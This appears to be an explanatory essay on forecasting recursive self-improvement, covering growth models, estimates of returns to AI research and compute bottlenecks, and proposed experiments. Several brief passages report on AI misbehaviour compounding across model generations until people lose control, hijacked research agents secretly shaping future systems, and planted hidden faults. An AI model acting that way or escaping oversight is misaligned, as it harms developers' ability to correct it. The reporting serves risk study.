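# Capability evaluations that would change estimates of recursive self-improvement risk

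## Self-improving AI and the estimates made of it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improving AI systems, including their own successors. In its mildest form, a human researcher decides what to try and an AI system writes the code. In its fullest form, AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments, train the next model and hand the work over to it, with no human involvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual activities would also design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

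Forecasters now try to estimate how likely recursive self-improvement is, how fast it would run and how much harm it could do. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they use the term to mean different things.

### What the term covers

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might come to surpass human ability, uses the "self" in self-improvement to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. Most researchers do not have in mind a single program rewriting its own code. In the narrow version, AI systems write better code and produce better designs for the next generation, including its chips. Improvement can also come through data, or through groups of AI agents that divide up the work and specialize. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated graders and computers. The loop is recursive because the gains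 from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and a company has not yet shown this if its AI merely writes more of its code every year.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research organization instead of a single AI agent. It points out that the self-improvement loop can be largely closed even while many people still work in it, as long as the organization checks and absorbs the AI's contributions efficiently.

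Researchers also use "self-improvement" for much more modest things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds the term applied to models that revise their own answers, models that train on text they produced, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out whole research projects. These can be sorted using a scale that Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015 and that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up. A computer virus that rewrites itself to escape detection modifies itself without getting better at anything. A program that searches for better neural network layouts produces improvements, but its search method stays the same and the gains shrink; Yampolskiy counts this as weak RSI. Strong RSI requires a system to get better at improving itself.

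AI companies also define RSI differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It places this closed loop last in a sequence of stages, after people writing all the code, chatbots supplying snippets, agents editing whole files, and agents delegating hours of work to other agents. OpenAI treats RSI more as a matter of degree. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) refers to "progress toward RSI" and keeps "full RSI" for the far end, while a job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes an RSI team that builds systems to speed up research and ultimately to conduct it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines RSI more loosely still, as AI systems helping to train their successors.

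Under that last definition, RSI began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says roughly this in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, where he says researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. RSI has not begun under Anthropic's definition, so two people can agree on every fact about a company's research and still disagree about whether it has reached RSI.

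Critics tend to set the strictest requirements for recursive self-improvement. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Salvaggio asks where the "self" begins and ends, since every automated loop relies on some signal that substitutes for human judgment, and a signal that works for one task may fail for another. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, doubts in the same Live Science article that there will be a clear dividing line. If people hand over responsibility gradually, nobody may be able to identify the last model that humans built.

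### The fast loop and the fading loop

Most of the worry is about speed. Developers need time to test a new model and protect it from theft, and legislators need time to write laws for what it can do. Faster research does not by itself speed up any of this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, each stronger model arrives sooner and does more of the work on its successor, which leaves less time in each round to check that the new model is safe. Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that ten thousand AI researchers, each writing a thousand tokens (fragments of words) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what a thousand people reading full-time could cover. Those readers would have to trust summaries that other AI systems wrote. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also note a security risk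 in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*: research agents inside a company have insider access to its code, data and models, so an attacker who took over one of them could secretly shape future systems. Anthropic warns that the occasional misbehavior of today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

Others expect the loop to fade out. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, in which case AI systems would have to get much better just to keep the pace steady. Research is also limited by constraints that intelligence does little to ease, such as the time experiments take, chip manufacturing and finite data. Lermen's own simple case for exponential progress assumes that AI researchers overcome all of these. By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole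 job can go. If AI does 80% of a project's work instantly and people do the other 20% at the old speed, the project runs only five times as fast. Going any faster would require AI to take over some of the remaining 20%, which is likely to include the work AI does worst.

Salvaggio suspects that a sealed loop, which takes in nothing from outside, would get worse instead of better, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. AI agents that work in parallel are often copies of one model, so their ideas may converge, while research needs variety. Current training methods also work best where a computer can check the answer, which is much easier for code than for deciding what to study. Salvaggio's objection is weaker if a company keeps people, fresh data and real experiments in the loop, though this would slow it somewhat. Anthropic lists a stall among three possible futures, though it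 thinks a stall unlikely. A stall is possible, it says, because more computing power and data may not produce the judgment of a great researcher.

### Four questions inside one estimate

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that recursive self-improvement ends in catastrophe has answered at least four questions: whether AI systems can do the research, whether their work speeds up progress, whether the speed-up sustains itself, and whether safety work keeps pace. Evidence on one question may have no bearing on the others, as a few hypothetical results show.

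Suppose senior scientists review open-ended research projects without knowing who did them, and rate an AI system's projects as highly as those of experienced colleagues. Each AI project, however, cost more than a human team would have and took just as long. A forecaster should be more confident that AI can do the research. But the system would not speed up any company's work, and the result would give no evidence about later generations of AI or about safety.

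It takes a different kind of study to measure whether AI speeds up progress. A company might randomly select half of its research teams to work without AI tools for six months, give both halves the same computing power, and find that the teams with AI improved the company's models twice as fast. Earlier tests would already have established what the tools could do, and the experiment would show how much they speed up research in practice. Its result would cover only one generation of tools and teams that do no safety work.

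A speed-up sustains itself only if each gain in AI ability produces enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. In growth models, this condition is an exact threshold. If an economist studied records from the years before AI wrote any code and found that each doubling in the efficiency of AI algorithms took much less extra research effort than forecasters had assumed, a runaway loop would be more likely. The finding would not show what present systems can do, how much they help today, or how good the safety methods are.

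Suppose a company plants hidden faults in fifty copies of a model, and a new inspection method finds all of them in an afternoon, when the old method missed half. This result would lower the estimate of risk without changing the expected pace of research. Opinions differ on whether such safety results will come fast enough. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but that nobody can assume safety will keep up. Lermen is more pessimistic, arguing that automation may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, because capabilities work has clear scores for an AI system to aim at, while researchers still disagree about what it would mean for a system to be aligned, that is, to reliably pursue what people intend.

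If all four questions had yes-or-no answers, the estimate would be a product of probabilities, each conditional on the answers before it. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to AI being able to do the research, 80% to a real speed-up, 30% to the speed-up sustaining itself and 50% to safety work falling behind. These invented numbers give a product of about 11%. Even a spectacular demonstration that raised the 90% to certainty would increase the product only to 12%, while a less striking finding about research returns that raised the 30% to 60% would double it. This estimate covers only the runaway case. Safety work could also fall behind if the loop faded after one large jump, and an attacker who took over a research agent could do harm without a loop.

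### Uplift, acceleration and the milestones

Much confusion in this field comes from mixing up how much AI helps researchers with how much faster AI improves. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of a worker or team. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold uplift as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Someone who writes four times as much code does not necessarily meet that standard. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Some forecasters therefore quote a separate "coding uplift", which is usually larger.

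Acceleration of progress is the rate at which AI capabilities are improving divided by an earlier reference rate. Using more chips or hiring more people can raise it without any help from AI. When METR assessed Anthropic, it therefore asked separately whether progress had sped up and how much of the change came from AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

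Even when AI causes all of the acceleration, the acceleration is much smaller than the uplift. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers speed up only the algorithms, so to double the overall pace they must improve algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast as before. That takes both labor and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train or run the final model. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes progress on algorithms proportional to the square root of the product of labor and experiment compute. With experiment compute fixed, doubling progress on algorithms takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times, so doubling the overall pace would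 take a labor uplift of roughly four to nine. The uplift then has to keep growing to maintain the new pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. These figures assume that labor and compute matter equally, but the uplift has to exceed the acceleration as long as compute matters at all.

When experiment compute is scarce, a research team gains less from writing code faster and more from choosing better experiments. That skill, called research taste, consists of judging which questions and experiments are worth the resources and interpreting the results well. It distinguishes two milestones that forecasters often cite, both from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

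The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) informally defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) formally defines it as an AI that, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI.

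The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes later. A company would prefer SARs to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Formally, a SAR must qualify as an AC and, using another 1% of the company's computing power, show research taste as good as that of a staff in which everyone matched the top researcher. A company that had reached only the AC milestone could still have to wait for people to decide what to try next.

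### When a result counts as evidence

Suppose a man thinks there is a one in four chance that the family next door is on holiday. At eight in the evening he notices that their windows are dark. He estimates that the chance of this is 90% if the family is away and 10% if they are at home. Dividing 90 by 10 gives a likelihood ratio of nine, which means that dark windows are nine times as probable if the family is away as if they are at home. He updates his estimate by multiplying the odds by this ratio. A one in four chance is odds of 1 to 3, which become 9 to 3, so the chance that the family is away rises to three in four. If he had looked at three in the morning instead, the ratio would have been close to one, because the windows would be dark at that hour whether the family was away or asleep, and his estimate would barely have changed.

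A higher score on a coding test, however impressive, gives forecasters no reason to change their estimates if they already expected it. One who expects a runaway loop of self-improvement and one who expects the loop to fade may both have predicted that the next model would do better. They would learn more from watching a company that had handed all its coding to AI while its stock of chips stayed fixed, because the first forecaster expects progress there to keep speeding up and the second expects it to slow.

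## What growth models say about a self-improvement loop

These two forecasters disagree about whether AI progress will speed up more from better systems doing more research than it slows down from easy discoveries running out. Economists weigh the two effects with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Several groups have applied it to AI to ask whether progress could accelerate itself through better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. This is called a software intelligence explosion.

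### The Jones model

The output in the model is software efficiency, written A. It rises when a system needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance, so if this year's algorithms match last year's results with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. The input is research effort, R, which combines the work of researchers with the experiment compute they use. Leaving out a constant, the equation is:

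growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger research effort helps at any one time. It is normally below 1, because a larger group of researchers duplicates more work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and research effort is constant, the growth rate falls as A rises.

To keep A growing at a steady rate, R has to grow too. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2. When A doubles, the denominator quadruples, so R must also quadruple. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires two doublings of research effort. The ratio λ/β, here one half, is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once.

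Under full automation, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R also doubles. The growth rate of A then becomes A^λ / A^β. Every improvement raises the growth rate if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and lowers it if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a hypothetical company in a report for the research organization Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The company starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. After two months, its chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows, and r is about 0.63. If the number of papers needed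 instead rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, r is about 1.7. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, and a little over 1 month, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Discoveries get harder in both versions, but the loop speeds up if they get harder more slowly than the workforce grows.

A loop that slows down over time can still be fast at first. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would rise about thirtyfold within the first year. If r were 3 instead, the next three doublings would take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days. A forecaster who is sure that r is below 1 can therefore rule out a runaway loop, but progress in the first year could still be fast enough to be dangerous.

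The infinite growth in the eight-month example depends on doubling times becoming arbitrarily short. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time to go once around the loop shrinks towards zero. If training and checking a new model always takes at least a few weeks, growth may be faster than exponential for a while, but it can't reach infinity in finite time. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the overall exponent 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β. Both pass 1 at the same point.) *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* quantifies this limit. If each round of development takes six months and multiplies the effect of a small improvement by 1.5, that effect can't grow faster than 1.5 times every six months unless the rounds get shorter, however many chips or researchers are added.

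### An estimate for language models

Researchers can estimate r before any company has automated its research. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated r this way in 2025 for the research group Epoch AI, mainly with data on OpenAI since late 2022.

They express growth in natural logarithms, where 1.1 a year means a tripling. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, OpenAI's spending on compute by 1.3 and its staff by 0.85. To combine the two inputs, Ho and Whitfill weight each by its share of research spending, which in a competitive market should match how strongly progress responds to it. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. Counting only research staff and including their shares in the company, along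 with a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. They take the middle, 0.67:

growth of R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly the threshold, but it describes a company that buys more chips every year. In a software intelligence explosion, only labor grows. Ho and Whitfill therefore assume that the inputs combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, R = K^0.67 × L^0.33, where R is research effort, K is computing power and L is labor. Doubling labor alone then raises research effort by only 26%. Holding computing power fixed multiplies r by the labor share, one third, which leaves about 0.32. At that value, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before.

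The choice of compute share makes little difference to the conclusion. The discounted figure is 0.40 at a 59% share and 0.23 at 75%. The growth rate of software efficiency matters more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The lowest covers only small-scale runs of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while the highest covers everything that goes into a model. With the tenfold figure, Ho and Whitfill's formula gives an r of 2.0, or 0.67 after the discount.

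Ho and Whitfill doubt both their data and their model. They also measured research effort by the number of published papers, and got central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, all of which fall below 1 after the same discount. But a count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", a design that language models depend on and that was inspired by work on images. OpenAI's payroll likewise leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Academic labor and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. For research output, they had only an average growth rate and had to assume that progress was steady, although models trained to reason at length may have sped it up.

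Their doubts about the model are harder to resolve with better data. Jones wrote his equation for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion research would increase many times over. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough staff could make any amount of progress in five minutes. It also counts workers without accounting for increases in their intelligence. If one brilliant researcher is worth a great many average ones, the calculation understates r. But if intelligence counts as an input, output should arguably be measured by intelligence too, and intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower the estimate of r.

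An r of 0.96 is therefore poor evidence about which side of the threshold the loop is on. The discount for fixed chips matters more, since it would still determine the answer if r were twice as high.

### How far labor can replace computing power

Under Cobb-Douglas, extra labor always helps, though less and less. Economists often use a more general formula, with a constant elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another:

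speed of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K and L both equal 1 today, and α is the compute share. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ (rho) is zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, so with K still at 1 the speed can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With α at one half and ρ at −0.2, an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. With Ho and Whitfill's compute share of two thirds and the same ρ, the limit is 7.6 times.

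| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if the compute share is 1/2 | Ceiling if the compute share is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Progress cannot keep accelerating as it nears a ceiling, and it slows as ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would fade before efficiency rose tenfold.

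Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15, may not apply to an intelligence explosion. The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed by a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also concern larger workforces, while AI researchers would be getting smarter and faster as well. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever they have in abundance. Factories need years to do that, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might need days.

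Davidson also objects to treating computing power as the fixed input. Researchers need to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A skeptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving.

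Davidson chooses a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mostly because lower values imply ceilings on the speed-up that he finds implausibly low. With unlimited talent, he argues, a company could stop failing experiments early, learn more from small ones and optimize every part of the system. This argument is weaker than the historical one because it relies on a judgment about how high the ceiling must be, rather than a measurement, and because it depends on his compute share of one half. At a share of two thirds, ρ has to be above about −0.18 to allow even a tenfold speed-up.

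He adds that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 lead to similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but the results diverge well before that. With equal shares, ten times the labor speeds progress 2.8 times at a ρ of −0.2 and 3.2 times at zero. With a thousand times the labor, progress is 10 times faster at −0.2 and 32 times faster at zero.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to the formula itself. He imagined a company with today's chips and one slow researcher, Bob. Using a low ρ and today's shares, Bob could calculate that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times faster. Real companies, with merely human staff, already progress much faster than that. By the same reasoning, a large staff with only an abacus would have concluded that modern chips would hardly help. Greenblatt thinks a ceiling just above the present speed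 requires an odd coincidence, in which extra talent mattered a great deal up to the level of today's researchers and then stopped mattering.

He also points out that the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the labor devoted to frontier AI has grown by only three or four. If labor and chips were poor substitutes (a low ρ), there should now be so many chips per researcher that adding more would be nearly useless. Spending is more informative than these quantities, because the price of computing power collapsed over the same period and companies would have bought much more of it in any case. With a low ρ, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips get cheaper, and they have not.

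Davidson found the argument persuasive against the simple formula but less so against a version that counts near-full-size experiments instead of chips. The number of such experiments has not exploded, and companies have to spend more each year just to keep it constant. He defends the assumption of equal shares by arguing that companies compete hard for both researchers and chips, so neither can be close to useless at the moment. Greenblatt allows that the benefit of extra labor might level off at a point that hardly depends on the amount of computing power.

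The exchange leaves little support for the low ceilings, since they are based on data from factories, but it does not establish a high ceiling. Attempts to measure ρ in AI research itself have so far been inconclusive.

### Limits on working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, a company may be unable to use a million researchers at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and researchers must avoid repeating each other's work, share what they learn and combine it. These constraints limit how many researchers a project can use productively at any given time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, treats this limit as a quantity missing from the standard models. Raising the limit is also a research problem, and Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents are an early attempt at solving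 it.

If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the Jones model needs no correction. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. In that case, a high r is not enough to predict an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out in Trammell's model when the other inputs are fixed.

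AI agents might be easier to coordinate than people because copies can start with identical knowledge and exchange complete records of their work, but their similarity also makes them prone to the same mistakes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that larger groups solve many problems sooner but can solve only slightly harder ones. He concludes that models predicting an explosion assume far larger gains from parallel work than the experiments support. He acknowledges that few such experiments exist, and he extrapolates from about a hundred agents to a billion, which is as large an extrapolation as the one Davidson objects to in the estimates of ρ.

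### Where forecasters place the loop

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson consider an explosion plausible. They rely on Epoch AI's estimates of r in several fields. The central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, and the estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They expect bottlenecks in computing power and training time to slow the loop but not necessarily stop it, since better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs. In his later paper, Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 10–40%. He defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

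Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, wrote in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His main reason is that even an AI system that does research without human help faces diminishing returns. He still expects very fast progress in general, and superhuman performance in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and some programming. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Ideas also get harder to find in the toy company whose progress explodes, so the outcome depends on how quickly this happens.

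Cunningham and colleagues estimate from recent trends how much AI must increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. They assume that r is about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points to a model, and with r at 1, the next tripling needs three times the research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself if seven more points triple a company's research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

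The authors estimate the actual figure from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies could not show that AI helped engineers at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. That works out to about 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have taken about a tenfold uplift. The authors think even the fourfold figure is too high. Uplift also exaggerates the effect on research effort, which depends on chips as well as labor.

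The loop could still pass the threshold for two reasons. First, the 9% is an average that includes a time when coding agents were weak, so the newest points may be worth more. Second, the result is sensitive to how fast software efficiency grows. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, r is about 2.1 and the loop needs only 7% per point, less than the 9%. But r could also be lower, because research input may now be growing much faster than the assumed tripling. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

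On a common scale where 1 is the threshold, Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is 0.1 to 0.2, Ho and Whitfill's is 0.32, and Cunningham and colleagues' is about 0.6. The largest estimate describes today's companies, while Ho and Whitfill's describes a company with no human researchers. This is partly because Ho and Whitfill count only how many AI researchers a company can run, while the productivity survey behind the 0.6 also reflects how much better newer models are at the job. If smarter models are worth much more than additional copies, forecasters should give the 0.32 less weight. The 0.6 is too high if staff overstate how much AI helps them.

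### Partial loops and wider loops

An acceleration could be confined to one kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI systems might become very good at raising benchmark scores and cutting training costs while improving slowly at judgment or at learning in unfamiliar settings. Such systems could transform mathematics and software before having much effect elsewhere, though a narrow system might discover a training method that improves the broad abilities too.

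The loop may also cover only some parts of AI research, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose that half the cost of training a model comes from steps that AI can improve, and the other half from steps it cannot. Even if the cost of the improvable half fell to nothing, overall efficiency would only double. Some of the improvable steps may also have little room for improvement. For example, if the code that controls the chips already gets 50% of the performance the hardware allows, better code can at most double that performance. A company could therefore see progress accelerate for several months and then slow down, even if its measurements were accurate throughout.

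Other feedback loops run outside the software. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with feedback between fields of research, where progress in one helps another. Growth becomes explosive when the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none could alone. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

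The low estimates from Ho and Whitfill are consistent with this because they hold the stock of chips fixed. In a simple model where the strengths of two loops add, software might contribute 0.4 and the economy 0.7, for a total of 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop because companies have to earn or raise money and build hardware. A forecaster convinced that the software loop is weak should therefore lower the probability of an explosion within months by more than the probability of one within a decade.

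### What an experiment would have to measure

To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how fast software efficiency and each research input grew over the same years. Reliable figures for the training compute of leading models largely stop in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research, and they ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, data, experiments and AI labor.

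Measuring ρ requires a deliberate change in the mix of labor and computing power. Companies could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of each, along the lines of an experiment that Ho and Whitfill propose, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. But a doubling is too small a change to settle the dispute about ceilings. With equal shares, twice the labor speeds progress by 41% if ρ is zero and by 40% if it is −0.2. A hundred times the labor makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is zero and 6 times as fast if it is −0.2, a difference that an experiment could detect. A company could run such a trial by using a hundred times as many agents, since it can't hire that many people.

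A different kind of trial would measure how much a gain in AI ability increases research effort. Some teams would work with a new model and others with an older one, all with equal computing power. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a loop can sustain itself only if a model five ECI points better roughly doubles a team's research effort. If the increase were only a fifth, the loop would be well below that threshold, regardless of how productive the teams believed they were.

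To measure the limits on parallel work, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, for the same length of time. Researchers could see at what group size the agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Keeping the period fixed matters because a long project also uses up the easy ideas, and its results would mix that effect with the effect of duplication.

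The remaining quantities can only be observed over several generations of models: how long a round of development takes, how much of an improvement found by AI carries over to the next model, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that a steep benchmark curve cannot substitute for measuring them, because spending more on chips and staff can produce rapid progress in a loop that is below the threshold, and a loop that has just crossed it may at first amplify improvements too slowly for anyone to notice.

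## Measurements of what computing power, data and scale contribute

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labor can replace computing power inside AI companies and got opposite answers from the same data.

### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu, like Greenblatt, looked at how companies changed their spending as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They covered 2014 to 2024. The elasticity of substitution is roughly the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If it is below 1, adding labor without adding computing power can increase research output only up to a limit.

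A dataset of 27 observations covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with each observation describing one company in one year. The first fit to these data gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labor a good substitute for chips. The second gave −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which a company can only use labor and chips in fixed proportions.

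The first fit treats raw computing power as the input to research. The second counts near-frontier experiments, as in Davidson's reply to Greenblatt, by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its models. A company with ten times the chips can therefore run no more experiments if its training runs have also grown tenfold. Over the decade, chips got cheaper but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. If chips are the input, that growing share suggests companies were substituting compute for labor as it got cheaper, whereas if experiments are the input, it suggests they kept paying the rising price because they could not do without them.

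The second result also depends on an assumption about missing data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and all the variation in experiments per employee comes from hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio of research to training compute would not bias either elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, it could distort both, the second one badly.

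More observations of the same kind would not help much. Chips got cheaper as training runs got bigger, so a regression can hardly separate the two effects. Eleven of the 27 observations come from DeepMind, and many of the wage figures are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the second elasticity stayed near zero, but the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 and within the range Davidson considers plausible.

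The first fit has better data, but adding the size of training runs changed its answer. This counts against it, because the answer should have stayed the same if the fit were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Forecasters can point to a fit that agrees with them whether or not they think chips are the bottleneck, so they have little reason to change their views.

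### Improvements that need scale

The two fits give different results because nobody knows how large a useful experiment has to be. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest training run, it can do a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-size run would use. A shortage of compute would matter even less if AI systems became better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

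*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes work by Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, who sorted past algorithmic advances by whether they help at every scale or only in large models. They measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if a method reaches the same performance with half the computing power. The full study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), reports a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model for each word. Both gains depend on scale. Layer normalization and rotary position embeddings, which help at any size, have gains of about 1.7 each.

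The team also trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) with and without several of these changes. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (needs scale) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (needs scale) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
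| Layer normalization (any scale) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (any scale) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together (any scale) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

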